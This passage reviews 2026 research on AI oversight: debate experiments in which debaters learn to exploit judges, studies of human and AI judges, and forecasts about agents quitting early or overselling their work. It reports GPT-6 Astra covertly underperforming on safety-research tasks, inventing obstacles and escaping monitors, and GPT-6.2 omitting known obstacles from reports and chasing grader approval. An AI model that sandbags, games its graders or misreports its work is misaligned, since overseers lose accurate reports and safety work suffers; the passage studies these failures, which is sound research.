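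Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. It made a larger difference later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, so her reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding Bob kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. This is especially useful when work is hard to check, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

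Bob can also learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but leaves little room to explain a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

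Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied the judges instead of training the debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study had 507 human participants and deliberately included many who started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate helped people correct false beliefs and raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer.

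Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding judges didn't reliably help the models, but among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This matters for training because AI judges would have to give most of the verdicts.

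Neither experiment involved agents carrying out tasks. In the 40-file review, a critic with access to the trace could name a file the agent hadn't opened, and the judge could easily check that claim. But there may be no single fact a judge could check to confirm a flaw in a business strategy.

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether debate helps, but debate would be most useful where such tests are impossible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, covers only fields where answers can be verified.

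### Greenblatt's forecasts and later evidence

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the misbehaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for models at the time. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work, and thought similar misbehaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work.

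Eight months later, the evidence is mixed. Some models now rarely cheat on some tests, such as the one TechRadar described. But in OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz adds the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

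*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another problem OpenAI found, which is specific to safety research. Its researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and 16% when they were presented as work on AI capabilities. The researchers' monitors didn't flag most of the sessions in which the researchers had first noticed the problem.

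Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy. Astra may simply find the tasks suspicious and be reluctant to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful increased the gap by half.

These results don't settle whether the forecasts are right, because the year isn't over and the tests didn't use tasks chosen to match Greenblatt's. Astra's invented obstacles also show a weakness in rewarding agents for admitting failure. An agent could earn that reward by inventing an obstacle to a task it could have completed, and the grader may not be able to tell that the obstacle is invented when the work is hard to check.
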